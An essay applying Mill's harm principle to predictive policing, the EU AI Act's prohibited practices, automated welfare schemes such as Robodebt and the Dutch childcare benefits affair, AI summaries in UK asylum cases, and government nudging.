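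Mill holds that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in. He would ban poison if murder were its only use, but since it also has honest uses, he prefers a register of buyers. He thinks the law should normally leave drunkenness alone, but if a man has been convicted of drunken violence, it may penalise him for getting drunk again and punish him more severely if he commits another offence in that state.

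This restriction follows from a conviction and concerns the condition that made the man violent. He can avoid the penalty by staying sober. Mill does not suggest extending the restriction to the man's brothers, or to other drinkers of his age and trade, even though they might also be more violent than average. He never discussed statistical predictions, but he commented on a law that let the police act on suspicion against a whole class of people.

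### The Contagious Diseases Acts

In the 1860s about a third of Britain's soldiers and sailors reportedly caught venereal diseases. Parliament responded with the Contagious Diseases Acts of 1864, 1866 and 1869, which applied to garrison towns and ports. According to *Mill on Liberty and on the Contagious Diseases Acts* (Waldron, 2007), the first Act passed at dinner time with about fifty members in the Commons, and most of those who noticed it thought it was about cattle. By 1870 the Acts covered 18 named districts, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

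Under the Contagious Diseases Acts, a policeman who suspected a woman of being a "common prostitute" could ask her to sign a "voluntary submission" to regular internal examinations. If she refused, he could take her before a magistrate, who decided without a jury whether she was a prostitute. If she still refused, she could go to prison. If the doctors found she had a disease, the authorities could hold her in hospital for up to nine months (McGlynn 2012, *John Stuart Mill on Prostitution*). The Acts did not require men to be examined.

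Prostitution was legal, and the law did not define it. William Acton, a doctor who supported the Contagious Diseases Acts, suggested that the police look for women who went to places where only prostitutes went, at hours when immoral people were usually out. He called identifying prostitutes more a question of "mannerism" than anything else. Josephine Butler, who led the campaign for repeal, warned that a man could denounce a girl to the police because she had rejected him. Waldron notes that there were few reports of the police suspecting respectable women, though one or two cases became famous. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1886.

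*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984) reprints the evidence Mill gave in May 1871 to a Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts. He said he had not studied how the Acts worked in practice and could judge them only by general principles. He thought they took away the security of personal liberty, deliberately from one class of women and incidentally from all women, since the police could apprehend any woman on suspicion.

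The chairman replied that a select body of police had applied the Acts with great care and that the commission knew of no practical abuse. Mill answered that officials tend to relax their precautions over time. If a power is easy to abuse, he said, "we ought always to presume that it will be abused". He also pointed out that the Acts' supporters wanted stronger powers because so many women evaded the existing ones, which shows how the failures of a preventive power can become an argument for extending it.

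Mill regarded the examination as a penalty, whatever the Acts called it, and wanted any woman accused of prostitution to have the same protections as other defendants. He thought only a very good prospect of wiping out the disease could justify such a measure, and he understood that even its supporters did not expect to wipe it out. He argued that if Parliament wanted to protect wives and children, it should act against the men who infected them. He proposed heavy damages, and divorce for an infected wife, once the harm had been proven.

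Some of Mill's objections to the Contagious Diseases Acts were about morality rather than liberty. He thought the Acts would encourage prostitution by making it safer, an argument that doesn't apply to predictions of burglary or murder.

### Waldron's reading of Mill's evidence

Mill's opposition puzzles Waldron, because the Acts aimed to prevent disease and the harm principle seems to allow that. He answers that the principle is a test of a legislature's reasons, and that how a law distributes its burdens is evidence of those reasons. If Parliament had simply wanted to stop infection, it would have examined the men too. Its actual aim was to prevent as much infection as it could by controlling women, which it would have had to defend.

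On this reading, each person whose liberty a law restricts may ask why preventing harm requires restricting her in particular. Telling her that everyone else is safer does not answer her question. Waldron makes the same point about American counter-terrorism laws after 2001, which took almost no freedom from most citizens because they mainly restricted people who shared a religion, ethnic origin or appearance with the attackers.

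Waldron thinks Mill was doing more than balancing the harm prevented against the liberty lost. That is probably right, since Mill maintained his objection to the Acts while admitting he did not know how much disease they prevented. But Mill also demanded a very good prospect of success, which does look like balancing, and Saunders points out that he left open the possibility of examining both sexes. McGlynn notes that Jim Jose and Kcasey-Renea McLoughlin challenge Waldron for giving too little weight to Mill's feminism. They stress that the Acts protected men's privileges at the expense of women's liberty.

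Mill's evidence therefore places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who proposes coercion based on suspicion, though it does not rule out all such coercion. Good conduct by the police so far is not enough to meet that burden.

### How crime prediction works

Place-based prediction uses records of past crimes to estimate where the next ones will happen. PredPol, an American program later renamed Geolitica, divided a city into squares about 150 metres across. Its developers adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks, because burglars often return to the same street within days. In a simple version, the expected rate of crime in a square at time *t* is

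λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds an amount for each earlier crime, at time *tᵢ*. θ is how many further crimes one crime typically sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The program ranks the squares for each shift, and officers spend their spare time on shift in the top twenty or so.

Person-based prediction scores people instead of places. Developers search past records for features that were more common among people who were later arrested or shot. The program then looks for the same features in other people. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police began testing in 2013, first relied on whether a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. Later versions used features such as age at the latest arrest and the number of arrests for violence. Police may visit people with high scores,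 watch them more closely or refer them to social services.

Both methods learn from police records of reported crimes and arrests. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they will record more offences there, and the program may send them back. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this by running PredPol's published method on drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

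That result would fail Waldron's test, because the harm drugs do cannot justify such an uneven burden. This objection applies less to crimes such as burglary and murder, which usually come to light without an officer on patrol.

### Do the predictions prevent crime?

The best result for place-based prediction comes from a randomised trial that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. In Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, the map squares the program chose contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those police analysts chose. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the program reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no clear effect. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol.

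Other trials have been less encouraging. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND Corporation researchers found no statistically significant difference in crime between districts that used predictions and those that did not. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues reported in 2021 that sending a marked car to the predicted squares in Philadelphia was associated with 31% less property crime than expected, but there were too few crimes to rule out chance. They found no benefit for violent crime.

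In 2023 the news site The Markup compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people later reported. Fewer than one in 200 matched. This result is less damning than it sounds, because any one small square will probably be quiet on any one shift, even in the worst part of town. A fairer test would compare the predicted squares with squares chosen by somebody who knew the town. Still, an officer who arrives in a predicted square should expect to find nothing happening there.

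Person-based prediction has a poorer record. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, also of RAND, studied the first Chicago list, which contained 426 people. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people not on it, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year had been on the list.

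The list's later history supports Mill's presumption of abuse. By 2017 the police had scored nearly 400,000 people, many of whom had never been arrested for violence. Chicago stopped using the scores in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

Britain has continued with both kinds of prediction. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based systems and 11 had used systems that assess individuals. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was trying to predict which people would commit murder. The ministry said the project was only for research. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for an AI crime map of England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and the full system by 2030.

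### A city of a million people

It is difficult to predict which individuals will commit serious crimes, partly because so few people do. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 will commit a serious offence in the coming year. Suppose also that a tool flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else, making it far more accurate than any real system has been.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
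|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,850 people flagged, 900 are true cases, or 1.8%. The other 98.2% would not have committed the offence. In general, if *p* is the proportion of people who will offend, *s* the share of them that the tool catches and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person will offend is

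*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The tool is still informative, since a flagged person is about 18 times as likely to offend as the average resident. But for half of those flagged to be future offenders, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,110 innocent people, instead of one in 20.

The result changes if the state uses the tool only on people with a relevant conviction. Suppose 10,000 people have convictions for violence committed while drunk, and 2,500 of them will do the same again. With the same error rates, the tool flags 2,250 of these and 375 of the others, so 86% of the people it flags would reoffend. A real tool would probably make more mistakes in this group, because its members resemble one another more than they resemble the general population. But the example gives a statistical reason for Mill's focus on people already convicted.

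### What may the police do to the people flagged?

If the city offers all 50,850 people a mentor or help finding a job, it compels nobody, provided they lose nothing by refusing. But the offer may still do harm if other people find out. In 2013 a police commander and a social worker visited Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with no record of violence, to tell him he was on the list. McDaniel told the news site The Verge that the visit had made his neighbours suspect him of being an informer. He was shot in 2017 and again in 2020, and blamed the visit both times.

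A curfew or detention is plainly compulsion, and the two readings of the harm principle treat it differently. The harm-causation reading allows the state to interfere only with harmful conduct, and a high risk score is not conduct. On this reading, the police may stop a flagged man because he is loading a gun outside his rival's house, but they may not impose a curfew on him because of his score.

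The harm-prevention reading gives the people flagged much less protection. Detaining all of them might prevent as many as 900 serious offences, so detention passes the first test. Any objection has to rest on weighing the good against the harm. The city would lock up about 55 people who would not have offended for each one who would, and for most offences that harm clearly outweighs the good.

Some offences are so terrible that even a small chance of one might justify state action. Safety rules for a block of flats tell people what to do, and those who follow them can carry on with their lives. A one in a thousand chance of an explosion can therefore justify such rules without a 1.8% chance of murder justifying a curfew, though a legislator could argue that it does. Mill's violent drunk can also avoid the penalty by staying sober. A young man with a high score because of his age and his friends'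 arrests cannot avoid the curfew, since he cannot change his age or undo the arrests.

Quarantine is a harder case for a Millian, because most people accept that a state may isolate someone with a deadly infection who has done nothing wrong. But quarantine differs from detaining people for predicted crimes in two ways. An infected person is dangerous whatever he decides to do, while a person who might commit murder can still decide not to. Doctors can also usually confirm an infection with a test that is right far more often than 1.8% of the time. The first difference would still matter if predictions of crime became much more accurate. A state that detains a man for a crime he has not yet chosen to commit denies him the chance to decide against it, and Mill's case for liberty depends on treating adults as able to make such choices.

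Police chiefs can reply that officers have always acted on suspicion, and that a program may be less biased than an officer's hunch. That is a good argument for using predictions to decide where to send patrols, if the program does better than officers do. It does not justify stopping individuals, because a hunch that was right 1.8% of the time would not justify a search either. In England and Wales, more than a quarter of police searches lead to an arrest or some other outcome, and many people think that is too few.

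Sending a patrol to a street doesn't compel anyone, but the officers may compel people once they are there. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, although officers may take it into account. If police use a program to decide which areas count as high-crime, its prediction about a street can become part of their reason for stopping someone who lives there. A Millian should want officers to justify each stop without relying on the prediction.

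The harm-prevention reading is the better account of Mill in other cases, but here it also needs his warning about the preventive function of government and Waldron's point that the state must justify a restriction to each person who bears it. Both readings then lead to nearly the same rule. The police may use predictions to decide where to patrol and whom to offer help, but they need evidence of what a person has done or is preparing to do before they compel that person.

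### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to some of these questions. Its Article 5 lists the uses of AI that the Act prohibits, and most of them have been illegal since 2 February 2025. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It left the existing bans in place and added two more, which brought the total to ten. In summary, Article 5 prohibits:

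- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same effect
- social scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
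- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by the police in public places, with exceptions
- making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent
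- making child sexual abuse material

The police may use live identification to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, which they can seek afterwards in an emergency. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

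### Social scoring

Under the AI Act, social scoring means using AI to evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the ban to companies as well as public authorities.

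Suppose a city moves a family down the waiting list for housing because the father often returns library books late. This is illegal under the Act, because library records have nothing to do with housing. Mill would probably agree. The library may fine the father for inconveniencing other readers, but making him wait longer for a home does nothing to protect them. Mill's restriction on the violent drunk is different because it concerns the drinking that led to the violence.

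Mill's principle goes further than the ban in one respect. A public health service might use data about patients' drinking to charge heavy drinkers more for treatment, so that they drink less. The data and the charge both concern health, and a court might find the charge proportionate. Mill would still object, because the charge is meant for the drinkers' own good.

China's courts are a less clear case, although their system depends little on AI. They keep a public list of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt, and bar them from buying plane tickets and seats on some high-speed trains. A Millian could accept this if it makes people who can afford to travel pay what they owe, since an unpaid creditor has suffered a definite harm. The same ban would be wrong as a punishment for criticising the government or playing too many video games.

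### The ban on profile-based crime prediction

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It says that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

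This is close to Mill's view that the state could restrict a person as a danger to others only on the basis of something that person had done, such as a conviction or visible preparations for a crime. A program that picked out women by where and when they walked, as Acton proposed, would probably be illegal under Article 5 if it were used to predict crimes.

The EU's ban is in one way stricter than Mill's principle, because it prohibits the prediction itself, whatever the police do with it. As worded, it would stop a city from using AI to identify teenagers as likely offenders by their family background, even if the city only wanted to offer them mentors. Mill would not object in principle to the offer. But Chicago's list was also supposed to help the people on it, and the police used it to find suspects. If officials can easily use a list for another purpose, Mill's presumption of abuse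 is a good reason not to make the list.

The ban is weaker in other ways. It does not generally cover predictions about places, and the word "solely" allows tools that combine a profile with other information, such as a person's criminal record. Mill would accept the use of a conviction for a related offence, but an arrest shows only that the police suspected someone. If the police restrict people because of a score based mainly on their own and their friends' arrests, they are still coercing people on suspicion.

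The AI Act classes many of the remaining person-based tools as high-risk, so their developers and users must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the 2026 amendment postponed these requirements by 16 months, until December 2027. Until then, police forces in the EU can use such tools without meeting them, although data protection law and the ordinary rules on stops and arrests still apply.

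## Does automated administration threaten liberty?

Governments increasingly use software to handle taxes, benefit claims and visa applications. Nearly everyone deals with a tax office, while few people will ever be flagged by a crime prediction program. The harm principle applies less easily here, because a state that pays for a family's childcare is helping the family rather than restraining it. Mill discusses this kind of government help in the last pages of *On Liberty*. He admits that it does not strictly belong to his subject, but gives three reasons why a government should often withhold help even when giving it would infringe nobody's liberty.

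### Mill's three objections

One of Mill's reasons for limiting government action is that people with a stake in a task usually do it better than officials. He discusses this only briefly because economists had already dealt with it.

Mill also argues that people learn by managing things themselves, so it can be right to leave work to them even if officials would do it better. His examples include juries, town councils and voluntary charities. A juror deciding whether a stranger is guilty practises weighing evidence and thinks about something other than his own family and business. Mill doubts that a free constitution can last among people without such practice. He adds that government operations "tend to be everywhere alike", so they offer fewer experiments to learn from.

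Mill thinks the strongest reason is that every new function adds to the government's power. He imagines a country where the government runs the roads, railways, banks, insurance offices, big companies, universities and charities, and pays everyone who works in them. Even with a free press and elections, he thinks such a country would be free only in name. Everyone who wanted a job or a promotion would have to get it from the government, and ambitious people would attach themselves to whichever party might come to power.

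### Why a better bureaucracy can be worse

Mill thought this evil would be greater "the more efficiently and scientifically" the state built its administrative machinery. Reformers of his day wanted to choose civil servants by competitive examination, and their opponents objected that government work would never attract the best people. Mill found this objection strange, because failing to attract them all was what would make the plan safe. If the government did hire all the ablest people, nobody outside it would know enough to criticise it.

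Mill pointed to Russia, where the tsar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials, who blocked decrees by not carrying them out. Even a revolution would change little, because the new ruler would have to give orders to the same bureaucracy. Mill did not think the officials were free either. They tended to sink into routine or rush into some "half-examined crudity" that appealed to a superior, and only criticism from equally able outsiders could prevent both. Mill warns in the book's last sentence that a state which "dwarfs its men" to make them more docile, even for good purposes, cannot accomplish anything great with small men.

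A government that automates its offices needs fewer clerks, so it leaves more of the country's talent outside the bureaucracy, which Mill would have welcomed. But automation also removes the clerks' power to obstruct. A clerk who thinks an instruction is unjust can question it, delay it or quietly make an exception, whereas a program applies it to every case. Automation would therefore help a minister impose a bad policy as much as it would have helped a tsar impose reforms.

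Mill's remedy was "the greatest dissemination of power consistent with efficiency", together with the greatest possible centralisation of information. Local officers would make the decisions. A central office would collect what they learned, add what other countries had tried, and share the results with everyone. It could compel local officers to obey the law, but otherwise could only advise them.

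Mill wanted to centralise knowledge about what works in government, not files on individuals. A ministry would be following his advice if it published the error rate of every town's benefits software, but merging everyone's tax, health and welfare records into one database would give it a new power.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A computer compared the earnings that claimants had reported while on benefits with the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. If a difference remained unexplained, the benefits agency, now called Services Australia, used an average of the yearly figure to calculate what the person owed.

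Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then gives up work, starts a course and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. She truthfully reported no earnings while on the benefit, but averaging treats her as having earned A$500 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have a debt of

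13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$2,600.

In fact she owes nothing. Students were especially exposed to this mistake because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the later public inquiry points out in The Conversation.

A clerk could have done this calculation on paper, and it used no AI. Automation mattered because it let the government make the calculation without a clerk looking at each case, which raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to claimants, who had to find payslips that were sometimes five years old to show that they did not owe the money.

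According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. An expert interviewed by the University of Sydney (2023) put the number at about 526,000. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government actually collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, sometimes through private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), this brought the scheme's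 cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than it had claimed from the public.

The royal commission, which reported in 2023, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS. Officials had reason to know this from the start. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Tribunals later repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. Beach (2026) described a "fiasco in public administration" in his judgment on the compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

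A demand for money that the state can enforce is compulsion, so the harm principle applies to Robodebt even though it does not apply to paying a benefit. The state may recover a real overpayment, because a person who keeps it leaves other taxpayers to bear the cost. But a student harms nobody by keeping money she was entitled to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats. It paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had met the conditions. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full share of the fees, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit rather than the part in doubt. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could leave a family owing tens of thousands.

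This case did involve machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to give new applications a risk score. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

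The government first estimated that the affair had harmed about 26,000 parents, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

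The model helped decide whom officials checked, but how much parents had to repay depended on a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Officials also targeted many families without any model, by investigating a childcare agency and stopping payments to all its customers. More accurate scores would have spared some innocent parents a check, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous bills. The severity came partly from a political panic in 2013 over Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch benefits, which fits Mill's description of officials rushing into half-examined ideas.

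Both affairs support Mill's claim that governments need able critics outside them. In the Netherlands a lawyer for some of the parents, a few journalists and two members of parliament exposed the injustice. In Australia legal aid lawyers brought the test case that ended averaging. But the royal commission's report, part of which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, found that three official watchdogs, the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal, had not hindered Robodebt. A government can ignore its critics for years if nobody has the power to make it stop.

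### Language models in asylum cases

Newer systems work with text as well as figures. Officials at Britain's Home Office still decide every asylum claim, but the department uses two tools built on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. One summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other finds and summarises information about conditions in claimants' home countries.

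In 2024 pilots, asylum officials given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, and those given an AI search tool saved 37 minutes a case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found no effect on the quality of decisions. But specialists had checked every summary before officials received it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test what happens when an official receives a bad summary. Officials also recorded their own times, and the Home Office had picked offices that were available rather than typical.

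All asylum caseworkers got the summarising tool in April 2026. Specialists checked 203 of its summaries over the next four months, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 16 and 28%. The 22% is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists may have used a different standard. They checked only about 0.3% of the cases, based on the campaigners' estimate of the total.

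Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the marking of summaries is flawed because a summary can fail for being inconsistent or useless as a guide to the case, but not for leaving out important facts. Suppose a woman says in her interview that the police arrested her brother for belonging to the same political party as her. If the summary omits this, an official who relies on it may never find out. She could correct the record of her interview, but she cannot see the summary, and the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses AI.

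The government answers that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces it. That goes slightly too far, because people read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But some of the officials who read a third faster were probably skimming. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, though claimants would still have no way to spot the ones that remained.

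### Is software fairer than officials?

The best argument for automation is that officials can be arbitrary too. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of winning asylum from one judge and a 5% chance from another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A claimant whose future depends on which judge she gets is subject to that judge's temperament, and a program that treated like cases alike would free her from that.

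Software is also easier to test than an official. An auditor can run the same application through a program twice, changing only the nationality, and see whether the result changes. The same test doesn't work on an official, who remembers the first application and may not know his own prejudices.

These advantages depend on the rule being right and on someone being allowed to test it. Robodebt was consistent, but it made the same mistake about everyone with irregular earnings. A mistaken rule in a national program harms everyone it applies to, not just the people who come to one prejudiced clerk's desk. The Dutch authority could have tested its model for bias against foreigners at any time, but outsiders could not.

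### What does the state owe the people it decides about?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, judge automated systems by whether they wrong people rather than by whether they harm them. In their view, a system can wrong people by subjecting them to conditions they could not reasonably endorse, or by denying them information they are owed. People need such information to make plans, carry them out, and form their own view of their situation. Their book describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an American whom a data company confused with a woman of the same name who faced drug charges. Taylor lost a job offer because of the mistake, and could do nothing about it until she knew it had been made.

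The book also describes "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility for what happens. A minister does this if he approves a rule that produces a false debt and then blames the computer.

European law gives people some of the information they are owed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, people can usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in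 terms she could understand, how the check had used her data to reach its result. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

An explanation like that would have helped many victims of Robodebt. A student who was told "we divided your yearly income by 26" could have seen the mistake at once. The Dutch parents needed to know why the authority had picked them and why a small error cost them a year's benefit, and the model's score explained neither.

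However, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only where a machine decides alone, which leaves a large gap. The Court of Justice narrowed it in 2023 by ruling that a credit score counts as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. British safeguards also cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they probably don't protect an asylum claimant whose case an official decides after reading a faulty summary. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a person made the decision, but the EU has postponed most of the Act's rules for such systems.

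The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who use algorithms to exercise power over a community must be able to explain themselves to its members in general, not just explain each decision to the person concerned, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they are using that power legitimately. Robodebt supports his view, since people who appealed to a tribunal could get their own debts cancelled, but the scheme carried on against everybody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Mill's remedy also requires this, because critics outside the government can't do their work without the information.

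### Liberty, competence or dependence?

Robodebt and the Dutch affair were failures of competence and legality, so a defender of automation can say they are not evidence against software that works. Mill's strongest objection still applies to such software, because he worried about dependence on government and thought a more competent administration would make it worse. People who rely on the government for their income and careers have reason to fear displeasing it, and they cannot replace its officials if they cannot do without them. This is close to the republican idea of domination, since people in that position are less free even if the government never mistreats them.

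History since 1859 counts against the strong form of this claim. After 1945 Britain nationalised the Bank of England, the railways and the coal mines, yet voters kept voting governments out, and later governments sold much of what had been nationalised. Mill could reply that enough able people still worked outside the state, in the press, the unions and the universities, to oppose it. If so, a large state is compatible with freedom as long as it has capable critics, and the size of its administration matters less than he thought.

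Automation can even reduce the kind of dependence Mill feared. A pensioner who is paid each month under a published formula still depends on the state for money, but she does not have to flatter anyone to get it, and she can vote against the government without risking it. She is much worse off if the formula is secret, or if an official can stop her payments because of a score that nobody will explain.

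Mill's warning about a state that dwarfs its men applies to some kinds of automation more than others. A tax office that fills in people's returns spares them a chore that taught them little. But when a town lets software decide where to build houses and which library to close, its residents lose the practice in common affairs that Mill valued in juries and local councils, even if the software decides well. Officials can lose skills too. A caseworker who has read summaries for ten years may no longer be able to find the crucial sentence in a 50-page interview, and a ministry full of such caseworkers would have trouble telling when its software was wrong.

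## May government use AI to steer people for their own good?

A government that holds people's tax, health and work records could use AI to advise them as well as to assess them. It could recommend a pension, a training course or a medical treatment, and design the forms so that most people accept. Mill lets the state advise people for their own good but not compel them, so a Millian has to ask whether such a system advises or compels. A system that knows a great deal about people may also weaken one of Mill's main arguments for leaving them alone, which is that they know their own circumstances best.

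In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Officials have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of a particular person. An official may know that people of sixty should usually avoid risky investments, but not know that one sixty-year-old man has a house to sell and nobody to leave the money to. Mill adds that people care more about their own well-being than anyone else does. He concludes that when society interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

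### Can a machine know better than the chooser?

This argument faced difficulties before AI. Behavioural economists have found many cases where people choose badly by their own standards. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described these findings in *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021) as a challenge to the argument from knowledge. In 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor published a study of 23,894 employees choosing health insurance at an American company. Most picked a plan that would cost them more than another available plan, no matter how much medical care they needed. They presumably knew more about their own health than the company did, but they got the arithmetic wrong.

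AI can do the arithmetic of comparing health plans, and it can also replace some of the general presumptions. A program trained on millions of people's medical bills can estimate next year's costs for a 52-year-old man with diabetes and a bad knee, instead of treating him as average for his age. At the end of the year anyone can work out which plan would have been cheapest, so the developers can check the predictions and improve them.

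Most important choices allow no such check. If a woman asks whether to leave her job to look after her father, no later measurement will show whether she chose well. A system could learn from what others in her position did, but it would learn their mistakes along with their reasons. It could also learn from their regrets, but those may have depended on things she does not care about. AI is therefore likely to outperform people's own judgment first where they share a goal and the result can be measured, and much later, if ever, in decisions about how to live.

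Even an accurate prediction of regret would not justify force. As in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, an uncertain danger justifies only a warning, because only the person taking the risk can judge whether their reason is good enough. If an AI system predicts with 90% confidence that someone will regret an insurance plan, the danger is still uncertain, and there is plenty of time to warn them.

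### Nudges and choice engines

A government website might offer forty health insurance plans. The government could enrol everybody in a mid-priced plan unless they chose another, or it could list that plan first. Either would be a nudge, which Koralus (2025) defines in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* as, roughly, an intervention that changes what people do without changing their options. Many people would keep the mid-priced plan, some because they never read the form. That would help a man who would otherwise have picked a bad plan, but harm a woman with an expensive illness who never switched.

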